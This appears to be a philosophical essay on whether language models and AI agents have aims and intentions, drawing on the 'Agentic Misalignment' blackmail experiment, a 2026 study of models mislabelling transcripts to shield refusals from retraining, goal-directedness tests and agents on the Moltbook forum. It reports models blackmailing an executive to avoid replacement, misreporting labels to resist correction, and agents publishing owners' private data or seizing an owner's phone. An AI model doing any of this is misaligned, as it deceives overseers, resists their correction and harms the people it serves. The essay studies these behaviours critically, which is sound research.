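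Training may also direct a chatbot's outputs toward a goal its trainers don't share. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT that flattered users excessively. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, attribute this to a change in the model's instructions, but OpenAI also mentioned a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If that reward was partly responsible, the model flattered users because flattery had won approval, even though the company hadn't wanted this. A watch that runs fast also does something its maker didn't want, but it doesn't run fast because of any effect that running fast has had. So the flattery, unlike the watch's error, would be directed toward something other than the trainers' aim.

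That still doesn't make it the model's own aim. Chai and Railton, a computer scientist and a philosopher, treat agency as a matter of degree along seven dimensions: how far a system can represent its situation, have goals, form expectations, make decisions, plan, learn from feedback, and do all this without outside control. By this measure, a sponge larva that swims towards light and finds a place to settle on a reef has a little agency, while a grain of sand that follows the same path in a current has none. They describe chatbots as limited agents that answer queries and can't act directly on the world.

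On this view, people currently set most of an AI system's goals, though the system may form its own sub-goals and plans. A driverless taxi, for example, chooses the route to the destination its passenger specifies. Chai and Railton don't think an agent's goals must be set from outside, since people and other animals change their final goals as well as their plans. Reward training might make a chatbot more goal-directed while leaving it little control over its goals.

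People didn't choose their most basic aims either. A father gets up at night to feed his baby partly because ancestors who cared for their children left more descendants, but the aim is still his. A Kantian might answer that natural selection has no aims, so the father's aim can't be attributed to anyone else, whereas a chatbot's developers do have aims. But parents and teachers also have aims when they raise a child to be honest, and honesty can still become the child's own value, because she wants to keep her friends' trust and can later question what she was taught. It is hard to say what would make a value a chatbot's own in this way.

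So an aim can come from outside and still be one's own, but not every selection process produces one. Butlin similarly distinguishes functions from goals. Natural selection and learning both preserve features because of their effects, which can give those features functions. He reserves goals for whole systems whose learning uses information about how their outputs affect later inputs and rewards. A heart has the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts did so, but it has no goal.

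Chai and Railton point out another difference between people and AI systems. Natural selection favoured dispositions in humans to cooperate and care about one another, whereas AI agents start without such dispositions and learn from human-generated data. They conclude that giving these systems more autonomy is risky. The difference also suggests that if reward training does give a system aims of its own, those aims may not resemble human ones, even if its replies sound human.

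### What the trained network pursues

What a process selects for can differ from what the resulting creature wants. Natural selection favoured fathers who cared for their babies because this care spread their genes, but a father gets up at night because his baby is hungry. He may never think about his genes, and he may use contraception.

In these algorithms, a reward is a number that determines how the network changes. In the cactus example, the number never appears in the model's input, and no more rewards arrive after training ends. "Reinforcement" would be a less misleading name, because "reward" suggests a treat that the model hopes to receive. Researchers also call the trained network an "agent" by convention, often before anyone has investigated how it works. A more neutral term is "policy", which means a rule that gives the probability of each output for each input.

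A policy that gives advice 73% of the time might respond to complaints about plants out of something like habit. It might instead represent the user's problem and look for a way to solve it, or represent what raters tend to like. All three could earn the same rewards, so we can't tell from the rewards which one training produced. Pretraining on text by people who have aims could also have already produced a tendency to plan, which reward training then made more common.

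Butlin can accept all this because his account doesn't require a system to represent its reward. He counts even a simple method, Monte Carlo control, as sufficient for agency. It averages the total reward that followed each action in each situation, and doesn't have to represent what each action leads to. He also says his account of goals is not meant to describe what it is for a person to have a goal in mind, or for an animal to act from a goal rather than from habit.

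He also doesn't think that having a goal is enough for a desire. *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* explains this with the philosopher Warren Quinn's example of Radioman, whose inner state makes him turn on radios. Radioman sees no value in turning them on, so it seems wrong to say that he has a reason to do it. According to the slides, Butlin thinks that a desire must play a part in practical reasoning and come from processes that make a creature's desires fit together. A goal that designers write into an AI agent's prompt fails the second condition. It is an open empirical question whether the language model inside the agent has learned practical reasoning or has only learned to imitate people who reason.

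### Effects in the past and effects now

Psychologists can sometimes tell a goal from a habit in animals. In an experiment that Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published in 1981, rats learned to press a lever for food pellets. Away from the lever, the researchers then paired the pellets with a drug that made the rats ill. When the rats returned to the lever, it no longer delivered pellets, so they could not learn there that pressing now led to something unpleasant. They pressed it less anyway, apparently because they had connected pressing with the pellets and the pellets with feeling ill. In 1982, Adams reported that rats with much more training kept pressing after the same treatment.

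All these rats had learned to press because pressing had produced food, but only the first group's pressing still depended on whether they wanted the food.

After training, DQN is more like the second group. If the door stopped being worth points but the screen looked the same, the system would still pick up the key, because its estimates no longer change. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, reserves "action for reasons" for systems that use a model of their environment to search forward. His earlier paper gives the example of R-Max, which keeps one table of what each action leads to and another of the expected rewards. It uses these to calculate which sequence of actions to begin. If someone changed the door's value in the second table to zero, R-Max would no longer have a reason to pick up the key.

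A reward-trained chatbot could resemble either system, or each in different replies. If its advice about the cactus is a habit, it gives the advice because similar advice earned rewards. To give the advice in order to save the plant, it would have to represent that result, and its advice would have to depend on that representation. Its answer should then change if the user mentions that the cactus is a healthy yellow variety.

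But a changed reply wouldn't settle the matter, because the model may have learned separate habits for sick plants and healthy ones. The rat test was informative because the rats had not pressed the lever since the food became unpleasant. A comparable chatbot test would have to change the value of a familiar result in a way the model's training had not covered.

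## A model working through a long task: what would show that it intends a result?

An AI agent that handles a company's email may read dozens of messages, look up documents and send replies before it finishes a task. Even if all these steps lead to one result, the agent may not intend that result, because each step might only be a response to the latest message. Researchers can investigate this by changing what the steps would achieve, much as the psychologists did when they made the rats' food unpleasant.

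### The blackmail experiment

In June 2025, Aengus Lynch and colleagues published "Agentic Misalignment", an experiment in which language models worked for a fictional company. According to *Good Models, Bad Choices*, an account in the newsletter The Batch, the researchers gave each of 16 models a mission to promote American industrial competitiveness, along with access to the company's email. Each model then read messages revealing that the company was turning towards a "global perspective", that it would immediately replace the model with an updated version, and that the executive in charge was hiding an extramarital affair. Other details discouraged milder responses. For example, the model learned that the company's decision makers were unavailable and that writing to them would not change their minds.

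The researchers counted a run as blackmail if another model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, judged the response to be attempted blackmail and a text search found the right email address and certain threatening words. The programmer Simon Willison transcribed five of the rates in the table from Anthropic's chart, and Fortune (2025) gives the rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Model | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
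| Claude Opus 4 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |

These rates do not estimate how often the models would blackmail anyone in ordinary use. Fortune reported that an earlier version of the test left Claude Opus 4 no real options except to accept its replacement or attempt blackmail. Lynch and colleagues said they had seen no evidence of such behaviour outside experiments.

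When the researchers removed the threats to the model and its goals, the models behaved harmlessly, with one exception. In another version of the scenario, the replacement model had the same goals as the current one, and blackmail was less common but did not disappear, according to the news report *Anthropic says most AI models, not just Claude, will resort to blackmail* (2025).

Some models wrote down a reason before sending the threat. Grok 3 Beta wrote that blackmail was "risky and unethical" but might be "the most effective way to get his attention and force a delay". This looks like an answer to Anscombe's question "Why?". Unlike an explanation given afterwards, the reason was part of the text from which the model generated its email, so it could have guided what the model did.

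A model's written reasoning may leave out part of what caused its behavior. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes research in which a hint in the prompt often made models change their answers to test questions. The written reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence in only 20–30% of cases.

Later Claude models do much better on this scenario. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail after training on artificial scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. Because the training scenarios resembled the test, the model may have learned how to respond to this kind of story without changing what it would pursue elsewhere.

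Anthropic got the same improvement with about one twenty-eighth as much text by using very different examples, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. Anthropic reports in a longer account that this training reduced the rate of agentic misalignment to zero. This improvement is harder to explain as a habit specific to blackmail scenarios, because the model had practised advising people rather than acting. But the result doesn't show why the earlier models sent the threats.

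### A test of which results an agent intends

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, propose a way to pick out the results an agent is after. An agent intends an outcome if, were another action guaranteed to bring it about, that action would be just as good for the agent. If a is the action the agent took, a′ is an alternative and o is the outcome, the condition is

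value of a ≤ value of a′ with o guaranteed

Their first example is Alice, who waters her plants. Suppose she values the plants' growth at 10 and the effort of watering at -2. She doesn't care that watering also wets the garden path.

| What Alice does | What is guaranteed | Value to Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Waters the plants | Nothing | 10 − 2 = 8 |
| Stays indoors | Nothing | 0 |
| Stays indoors | The plants grow | 10 |
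| Stays indoors | The path gets wet | 0 |

If the plants were going to grow anyway, she would stay indoors, because that would be worth 10 to her and watering is worth only 8. So when she waters them, she intends them to grow. If the path were going to get wet anyway, staying indoors would still be worth 0, so she would still water the plants. She therefore doesn't intend to wet the path, even if she knows that she will.

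The full definition also covers chance. Suppose there is a 30% chance of rain, rain would make the plants grow without Alice's help, and she must decide before she knows the weather. Watering is still worth 8, while staying indoors is worth 0.3 × 10, or 3. If growth were guaranteed on dry days alone, staying indoors would be worth 10, so she would stay indoors without any guarantee for rainy days. Under the definition, she therefore does not intentionally cause the plants to grow if it rains.

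People often act for more than one reason. In another of Ward and colleagues' examples, Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction. Suppose each benefit is worth 5 to her and the gift costs 6, so giving is worth 15 − 6 = 9. If one benefit were guaranteed, keeping the money would be worth only 5, so no single benefit passes the test. If two were guaranteed, keeping it would be worth 10, so any pair passes. The definition counts all three benefits as intended because each belongs to a pair that passes. It excludes the charity's newsletter, which she will also receive, because guaranteeing the newsletter adds nothing to any of these pairs.

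Under the test, as in Anscombe's account, a man who pumps poisoned water only because it is his job does not intend the poisoning, which is a side effect. If he stopped pumping and the household were poisoned anyway, he would lose his wages, so stopping would not be just as good for him. Ward and colleagues say they are studying the intention with which someone acts, which they distinguish from intentional action. A philosopher could therefore accept their test and still hold that the man poisons the household intentionally.

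### Applying the test without looking inside

An observer cannot directly measure how much an outcome is worth to a language model, so Ward and colleagues offer a second version, in which the observer guarantees an outcome and checks whether the system changes its behaviour. They prove that the two versions agree if the system always does what is best for its goals, however its environment changes, and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so.

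They apply this version to systems that other researchers had trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin at the right-hand end of each level. Two of these systems behaved alike while the coin was in its usual place. When researchers placed the coin directly in front of one system, it ignored the coin and continued to the end, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. The other system, which had trained with coins in many positions, stopped heading for the end if it could get the coin sooner.

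Ward and colleagues also told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". When the user asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already said "banana", but kept going if the user had said "apple". It therefore passed the test for "banana" but not for "apple".

A thermostat would also pass this test, because it turns on the heating in a cold room but leaves it off if sunshine has already warmed the room. Ward and colleagues accept that their behavioural definition may cover a very broad range of systems, and consider it more appropriate the better a system can be modelled as a rational agent. The test can help identify what an agent is trying to achieve, but showing that a system is an agent requires other evidence.

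The test can also give the wrong answer, because a sentence meant to guarantee one outcome can change other things about the situation. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, then refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applying the test mechanically would imply that GPT-4 intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may have made GPT-4 recognise what it was translating, or may have changed how it weighed being helpful against avoiding harm.

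### What the blackmail case would require

The obvious outcome to test is avoiding replacement. A researcher could keep all the original emails, including those about the affair and the planned replacement, and add one saying that the board has permanently ruled out replacing the model. A control version would instead add a similar email about something irrelevant, such as an office move. If only the board's email made the model blackmail the executive far less often, avoiding replacement would be at least part of the threat's purpose.

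The condition without threats is a step in this direction, since a model that nobody plans to replace has no need to prevent its replacement. But removing the threats also removes the conflict and urgency that make the emails read like the opening of a thriller, so the models might have stopped blackmailing because the text no longer suggested that blackmail would follow.

To help test this explanation, researchers could also keep the conflict in the emails but reveal that the executive's family and colleagues already know about the affair. Threatening to expose it would then achieve nothing. A model that was only continuing a familiar plot might still threaten him, but one that was trying to stop its replacement would have no reason to.

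The version with a like-minded replacement guarantees a different outcome, that some model will go on pursuing the mission. Blackmail was less common in this version, which suggests that the mission was one reason for it. The remaining cases might mean that continuing to operate was another reason, just as Alice had several reasons for giving to charity, or that some models didn't take the new information into account.

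Because sampling makes the model's output vary from run to run, researchers would need to compare how often the model threatens the executive over many runs of each version. They would also need evidence that the model believed the board's email. If it thought the executive could still overrule the board, it would have a reason to threaten him even if it only wanted to avoid being replaced.

### Changing only the consequence

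An experiment on newer models comes closer to meeting these requirements. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, gave models transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an operator's instructions on ethical grounds, such as instructions to help maintain a mass surveillance system. The models had to label whether Sonnet had followed the instructions, and the correct label was "non-compliant".

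The researchers kept the transcripts the same and changed what the prompt said about the labels. In the standard version, developers would use transcripts labelled "non-compliant" to discourage similar behaviour in future models, so an honest label would help train away the refusals. In the reversed version, they would use transcripts labelled "compliant" instead. A third version didn't mention any such use.

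Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 attempts with the standard version, 16.7% with the reversed version and 27.8% when the prompt mentioned no consequence. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 74.4% of attempts with the standard version and 3.3% with the reversed version.

These models' labels depended on what the prompt said would follow from them, which is good evidence of directedness. If the models had misunderstood what counts as following instructions, or had a fixed habit of calling ethical refusals "compliant", their labels should have stayed the same when the consequence was reversed. The comparison also avoids a weakness of the blackmail experiment, because the standard and reversed versions both described a training process that would discourage some kind of behaviour.

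Ward and colleagues' test is slightly different because it guarantees the outcome. Reversing the consequence is like asking whether Alice would water her plants if water killed them. To match their test, the prompt could say that future models would keep the tendency to refuse, no matter which label the judge gave. A judge that mislabelled transcripts only to protect that tendency could then label them correctly.

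The 27.8% also needs a different explanation. When the prompt mentioned no consequence, the reasoning that Lynch and colleagues inspected usually relied on loopholes, such as treating a refusal as compliance with some higher instruction. A stricter definition of "non-compliant" cut Mythos Preview's errors in the standard version from 85.6% to 6.7%. Under that definition, the model returned no valid label in about three quarters of attempts, mostly because it deliberately declined to give one. So if it aimed to protect the refusals, it rarely tried to do so by giving a label that the definition plainly ruled out.

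Models from other developers gave the wrong label in 1.1% to 14.4% of attempts with the standard version. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking developers by these rates, because they chose transcripts about matters that Claude models often treat as morally important. They also searched for failures, so their rates aren't estimates of how often models mislabel transcripts in general.

### Lack of ability or lack of effort

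Knowing which result an agent is after doesn't tell us how persistent it will be. Bratman expects someone who intends a result to work out the steps toward it and take them, and a long task gives an agent many chances to fall short of this. But an agent that builds a poor tower, for example, may have been unable to build a better one.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two explanations. They define goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use its resources and abilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

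(actual score − random score) / (score with full use of ability − random score)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of five blocks. Choosing at random would give an average height of 15 cm, and the model can measure blocks well enough to average 17 cm. If its towers average 16.5 cm, it has achieved 1.5 cm of the possible 2 cm gain, so its goal-directedness is 0.75. A model that measures less accurately might only be capable of 16 cm, but if it reaches that height, it scores 1, even though its towers are shorter.

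Everitt and colleagues estimated what a model could do by testing it on each part of the task separately. They asked it to find the height of a single block using a measuring tool with random errors, which it could use any number of times. They recorded how far off its estimates were, then simulated which blocks it would have chosen if it had measured just as carefully while building the tower.

They used four tasks, with three to five blocks in each:

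- In the first, the model measured the blocks and built the tallest two-block tower.
- In the second, it knew the heights and had to say how to divide the blocks into two towers as nearly equal as possible.
- In the third, it also had to build those towers, while the software replaced a fifth of its moves with random ones and sometimes inserted distracting text from Wikipedia.
- The last was like the third, except that the model had to measure the blocks first.

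Most of the eight models fell short of full goal-directedness on at least some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but it built the towers without doing so, and they were not the best possible.

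GPT-4o showed a similar gap in building. It was almost perfect when told exactly which towers to build, but did no better than other models when it also had to plan them. The ranking of the models stayed roughly the same across the four tasks, which suggests the measure reflects something fairly stable about each model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, though they remained well below what its measured ability allowed.

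Everitt and colleagues describe this in terms of the models' motivation, but there are other possible explanations. For example, developers may have trained the models to keep their replies short, which would discourage repeated measurement. Everitt and colleagues measured only how far a model pursued the goal in its prompt, so a model with a low score might have been pursuing another goal, such as finishing quickly. They also assume that a model tries harder on a small task than on a large one that contains it.

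The measure is more useful for telling whether an agent that could take the necessary means actually takes them than for telling whether a model intends to build the tower. A bored student who measures each block once would score below 1 but still be building it intentionally, while a simple program that always measured each block a hundred times could score 1 without any such intention.

All the models date from April 2025 or earlier. Everitt and colleagues also tried reasoning models, but these often invented the software's replies instead of waiting for them, which made systematic testing difficult. The 2026 experiments by Lynch and colleagues cover much newer models, but they measure how often those models do something unauthorised or harmful, rather than how much of their ability they use.

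### Lessons from the apes

Summerfield and colleagues think that research on whether AI systems scheme has repeated mistakes psychologists made in the 1960s and 1970s when they tried to teach apes language. Washoe, a chimpanzee, signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Her trainers took this as evidence that she could combine words creatively, but they had no estimate of how often such combinations would occur by chance. Herbert Terrace later studied recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that Nim's trainers had been prompting him without realising it. Many of Nim's signs could be explained as attempts to get food or tickles by signing until somebody provided them.

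Summerfield and colleagues criticise research on AI scheming for relying on striking examples, lacking control conditions, using unclear theories of what would count as scheming, and choosing words such as "willing" and "pretending" that imply beliefs and aims. They do not claim that scheming is impossible. They say the blackmail scenario ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put strong pressure on the model, so we can learn little from it about what models would do in a less contrived situation.

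Defenders of such experiments reply that what an experiment needs depends on its purpose. Researchers need realistic conditions and good controls to estimate how often models will misbehave, but one clear failure is enough to show that safety training doesn't always work, however much they had to search for it. The blackmail experiment does show this. But sending a threat is a failure whether or not the model intends anything by it, so a claim about intention still needs the controls that Summerfield and colleagues ask for.

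One proposed control replaces the menacing story with a harmless one. Suppose researchers tell a model to recommend one dessert but also tell it that another is better. If it sometimes recommends the second, it has wavered between conflicting goals, as a model does when it sometimes resists an instruction to shut itself down. Nobody would call the dessert recommendation a threat to humanity. This is a good reason to be careful about claims of danger, but it doesn't settle whether the model acts intentionally, since a waiter who ignores his manager and recommends the better dessert does so intentionally.

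The objection to mentalistic language rests partly on a comparison with actors. An actor can play a gangster convincingly, even when improvising, without wanting to hurt anyone offstage. A language model can also play many characters, so a blackmail email it writes may tell us little about the model itself. The usual reply is that the comparison supports talk of beliefs and aims, provided that we attribute them to the character. Users mostly deal with one character, the helpful assistant, so it matters what that character would do. Deception is also hard to define without mentioning beliefs, because deceiving someone means trying to make them believe something you don't believe yourself.

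The reply justifies the vocabulary as a way to predict behaviour, but a fictional gangster doesn't have intentions as a real one does. The comparison with actors is also less reassuring when a model has tools. An actor who knowingly sends a real threat to a real person has threatened that person, even if he was in character. Whether the model resembles this actor depends partly on whether it treats the email as real or as part of a story.

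Investigators use the same vocabulary outside laboratories. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that the OpenAI agents behind the July attack on the company Hugging Face seemed mainly to want to understand how their evaluation's scorer worked. Such a claim about motive is useful if it predicts what the agents would have done in different circumstances, for instance if they had started with a full description of the scorer.

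### Malfunction or misalignment

Carchidi, in *‘Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled’* (2026), objects to the word "misalignment". A machine malfunctions when it fails to serve the ends people gave it. In his view, researchers who report "scheming" or "blackmail" call a malfunctioning system misaligned, which suggests it meant to act against its instructions. He names the blackmail experiment as an example. He adds that such research is possible only because the model can't choose otherwise, so whatever it does is a function of the test environment.

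A compatibilist would reply that an agent can respond predictably to its surroundings and still act for reasons. Predictability matters less than what the response depends on. Opus 4.8's labels depended on the consequences the prompt described for each label, as one would expect if the model were trying to bring about or avoid a result.

The wrong labels were a malfunction from the operator's point of view, since the operator wanted correct ones. But that doesn't explain why the errors nearly disappeared when the consequence was reversed. A broken thermometer's errors don't depend on what will happen if it reads correctly. An error can also be both a malfunction and intentional, just as a guard dog that bites its owner's guest has failed at its job but may have bitten him on purpose.

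Carchidi could answer that the sentence about consequences is also part of the input, so the model's environment still determines the label. He says the same would be true of a model that produced a mathematical proof and knew it was correct. His objection would therefore stand even if a model passed every test of what it was trying to achieve. It depends on his wider claim that people, unlike machines, can speak appropriately without their surroundings making them do so.

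## Agents posting on Moltbook: Descartes' test and speech that nothing prompts

Carchidi's contrast between people and machines seems to fit chatbots well, since they normally speak only when prompted. But in late January 2026, thousands of AI agents began posting on Moltbook, an internet forum, apparently without anyone prompting them.

### A forum for AI agents

Moltbook looks like Reddit, with posts, comments, votes and communities for particular subjects, but only AI agents are supposed to write there. Most of them run on OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to its owner's files, messages and tools. *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (Willison, 2026) describes how an agent joins. The owner sends the agent a link to a page of instructions, which it follows to create an account. The agent then sends back another link, and the owner claims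 the agent by posting a message on Twitter.

After that, the agent's visits depend on a "heartbeat", a timer that sends the model a message, usually every 30 minutes. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the model receives this message in the same form as one typed by a user. The message tells the model to read a checklist and follow it strictly. If nothing needs attention, the model gives a fixed acknowledgement, which the software discards. Moltbook's original instructions added a checklist item telling the agent to fetch a page from Moltbook's website at intervals of at least four hours and follow the instructions there.

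In Moltbook's first days, agents debated whether they were conscious, wrote manifestos against humanity and founded Crustafarianism, a religion about crustaceans. Others swapped practical tips. One explained how it had taken control of its owner's Android phone over the internet and used it to scroll through TikTok. Elon Musk called the site "the very early stages of the singularity".

Meta bought Moltbook in March, and the conversation there has since become more ordinary. *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026), an analysis by the Brazilian magazine Exame, compared posts from the early viral period with posts from June to September.

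| Subject mentioned | Early posts | June to September |
|---|---|---|
| Consciousness and existence | 5.4% | 1.1% |
| Crustafarianism | 16.7% | 0.7% |
| Engineering of agents | 15.7% | 27.6% |
| Security and permissions | 6.8% | 13.8% |

Ten accounts wrote 52% of the later sample, so the change may say more about a few busy accounts than about agents in general.

### How much people directed the posts

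An owner can direct an agent without writing its posts. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes files in which owners specify an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, and compares the result to a "programmable persona". Some owners probably give detailed orders, while others leave a lot open. One configuration in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reads: "Act on your own judgment. Do not wait for human input." An agent that takes the initiative after this is still following an instruction, although the instruction doesn't specify what to say. Moltbook's own instructions suggested subjects, including life as an AI agent, and these suggestions are an obvious source for some of the talk about machine existence.

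People could also interfere directly. Security researchers found that the site's database was open to anyone, which allowed a person to post as any agent. They also found that about 17,000 people controlled the site's claimed 1.5 million agents.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to tell from the timing of posts which agents were acting on their own. An agent on a timer should post at regular intervals, while one that posts when its owner tells it to will post irregularly. For each of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Li labelled accounts with a ratio below 0.5 autonomous (15.3%) and those above 1 human-influenced (54.8%), and treated the rest as ambiguous.

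This method will miss many autonomous agents, because an agent can wake up and decide not to post. Suppose an agent wakes every four hours and posts half the time, at random. The average gap between posts is 8 hours and the standard deviation is about 5.7 hours, so the ratio of standard deviation to average is 0.71. To get below 0.5, the agent would have to post more than three quarters of the times it woke. Li's method therefore most readily classifies agents as autonomous if they hardly ever skip a post. A ratio above 1 requires some further irregularity, but an owner who turns off a laptop at night could also cause that.

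Li's best-known conclusion is that people were behind the stories that made Moltbook famous. He traced six of them, including the consciousness posts and Crustafarianism, to the first account that posted about each, and none of these accounts was clearly autonomous. But he could classify the timing of only four. If 15.3% of accounts are autonomous, four accounts picked at random would include no autonomous ones about half the time. Li also notes that the stories became less common after a security breach forced owners to reconnect their agents, with posts hostile to humanity, for example, falling from 0.43% to 0.06% of the total. This drop is consistent with owners having prompted the posts, but also with a fad having passed. Li couldn't check his labels directly because he had no posts of known origin. People were probably involved in the famous posts, given how easy it was, but Li's evidence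 doesn't show how much of Moltbook they directed.

Owners also influenced their agents in ways they may not have intended. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 10,659 agents with their owners' tweets on 43 measures of subject, values, emotion and style. Agents resembled their own owners on 37 of them, but only slightly, with a typical correlation of about 0.07 and a maximum of 0.17. Using a different measure, *Form Without Function* (2026) found only a 1.9% overlap between owners' and agents' topics. The two results are compatible, since an owner who tweets about cryptocurrency more than other people do may have an agent that mentions it slightly more than other agents do but mostly posts about other subjects.

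The resemblance remained among agents without a public description. Luo and colleagues think it comes partly from everyday use, in which an agent reads its owner's messages and documents, although private configuration files could also contribute. They found that 34.6% of agents revealed personal information about their owners, such as details of work, health or money, that wasn't in the agent's public description. This information came from the owners, but it's unlikely that most of them asked for it to be published, so the decision to publish it probably wasn't theirs.

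### Descartes' test

Whether any of these posts count as unprompted speech matters because of an argument in René Descartes' *Discourse on the Method* (1637). Descartes imagined machines that looked and acted like people. He accepted that such a machine might utter words in response to what someone did to its body, such as asking what the person wanted when touched in one place or crying out in pain when touched in another. But he thought it could never arrange words in enough different ways to reply sensibly to whatever anyone said to it, as even the dullest people can. He argued that a machine needs a particular arrangement of parts for each thing it does, while reason can be used in any situation.

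Descartes' test looked for evidence of a mind, which he believed was an immaterial soul. Noam Chomsky compares it to using litmus paper to detect acid. Alan Turing, by contrast, thought the question of whether machines can think was too meaningless to discuss. His imitation game of 1950 replaced it with whether a machine could pass for a person in conversation.

Machines can now reply sensibly in conversation, which Descartes said they could not do. In a 2025 study by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges chatted for five minutes with both a person and GPT-4.5, which was instructed to adopt a human persona. They took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. Five minutes is short, but a chatbot plainly isn't limited to a fixed set of cries in response to touch. Using language to distinguish people from machines now requires more than checking for sensible replies.

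Géraud de Cordemoy, a follower of Descartes, had already suggested something in 1668. He thought a speaker with a mind could say things unconnected with her own state or with the conversation so far, and could give her listener ideas he didn't have before. Chomsky developed this into an account of what he calls the creative aspect of language use. Ordinary speech has three marks:

- It is unbounded. Speakers constantly produce and understand sentences they have never met before.
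- It is free of stimulus. Nothing identifiable in the speaker's surroundings or internal state fixes what she says.
- It is appropriate. What she says fits the situation, and other people can see that it does.

A 1959 review of the psychologist B. F. Skinner shows what Chomsky meant by the second mark. Skinner held that stimuli control what people say, so that a painting might make someone say "Dutch". Chomsky replied that the same person might have said that it clashed with the wallpaper, or asked whether her friend remembered their camping trip. He objected that Skinner could match each remark to a property of the painting, or of something else, only after hearing the remark ("We identify the stimulus when we hear the response").

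According to Chomsky, speech with all three marks is neither determined nor random. A doorbell's ring is appropriate, but pressing the button determines it. The output of a program that picked sentences at random would not depend on its surroundings, but it would rarely fit them. Chomsky says that a machine can be impelled to act but not inclined, whereas people are often inclined to act without being impelled. A hungry guest, for example, is inclined to accept a second helping but may still decline.

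### Carchidi's argument

Chomsky and other linguists explained the first mark with the mathematics of computation, which shows how a finite set of rules can generate infinitely many sentences. They did not explain how people choose a fitting sentence on a given occasion. In *‘Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled’*, a manuscript under peer review, Carchidi calls the ability to generate new structures "productivity" and reserves "creativity" for using this ability in a way that is stimulus-free and appropriate. He argues that language models are highly productive but not creative, and that people mistake improvements in productivity for improvements in creativity.

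His first reason is that a model produces nothing until it receives a prompt, and always produces something once it does. We can identify the prompt before seeing the reply, so Skinner's problem doesn't arise.

His second reason is that the models' replies are appropriate in the way a tool's results are, which he calls functional appropriateness. OpenAI said in 2019 that GPT-2 was far from usable, but by 2023 GPT-4 was scoring in the top 10% on a simulated bar exam. Carchidi thinks the models improved because people kept adjusting them until their outputs suited human purposes. He says the same kind of appropriateness applies to AI agents, even when they act some time after being instructed. In a published catalogue of 18 agent designs, every agent serves human goals, including one that tries to work out what the user wants before being told.

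Carchidi considers whether adding randomness could give an agent the missing freedom, since no stimulus would then fix what it does. He replies that this wouldn't make its actions appropriate or intentional. His reply is close to the luck objection to free will, and he is right about randomness alone. But a language model's probabilities already favour continuations that fit, so a sampled reply can be appropriate even though the prompt left several replies open. Carchidi therefore has to rely on his claim that this appropriateness is only functional.

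The other proposal is to let agents act on their own and see what they do, and he takes Moltbook as the test case. He replies that people register the agents and direct them to post on specific subjects, that the heartbeat prompts them, and that their posts are appropriate only as a simulation of human social media. The claim about subjects is too strong, because owners can specify subjects but don't have to, and the standard heartbeat message doesn't mention any. The evidence of human direction is enough to show that Moltbook isn't a clear example of free machine speech, but not that people chose the subject of every post.

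The conversations give Carchidi some support. Li found that when one agent commented on another's post, the second agent reciprocated only about 1% of the time, and that 93.8% of comments replied to a post rather than to another comment. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) asks whether the agents were being social or only performing "as if" they were. But people who talk past one another online still mean what they say, so a lack of conversation is weak evidence about intention.

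### What counts as a stimulus

People are never without input either. Someone who suddenly mentions a camping trip has been seeing, hearing and digesting all day, and may have just smelled wood smoke. Her brain does stay active without anyone sending it a message, whereas a language model does no computation between calls. But a programmer could remove this difference by running the model continuously and feeding its output back to it. It would be surprising if such a small change gave the model the freedom that Chomsky attributes to people.

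Carchidi can accept that people have inputs. He says that none of them fixes what people say, and that assuming some hidden combination must do so is circular. If someone claims that a woman's speech is only too complicated to predict, like leaves blowing in the wind, he asks for evidence. That is fair, but he needs evidence for the opposite claim too. The failure to find a stimulus that made her mention the camping trip is weak evidence, because nobody has had a complete record of her brain and everything that has affected it. We can identify a model's input because engineers built the system and can save the text. A reader who saw only the post about the Android phone would have no better chance of guessing the checklist behind it than Skinner had of guessing a remark from a painting. Part of the apparent difference between people and machines may therefore come from our having more complete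 records of machines.

At the end of the manuscript, Carchidi claims only that people and models currently seem to relate differently to their surroundings. He allows that science might one day explain ordinary speech, perhaps with a different idea of causation. This more modest claim is easier to defend, but it can't show that a machine could never be inclined.

A prompt can also start a process without determining what it produces. The standard heartbeat message is the same every time, yet an agent may respond with the acknowledgement, a comment or a long post. Dretske distinguished the triggering cause of a behaviour, which makes it happen now, from its structuring cause, which explains why that behaviour follows that trigger. The heartbeat is a triggering cause. It explains why an agent posted at noon but not why it wrote about a phone.

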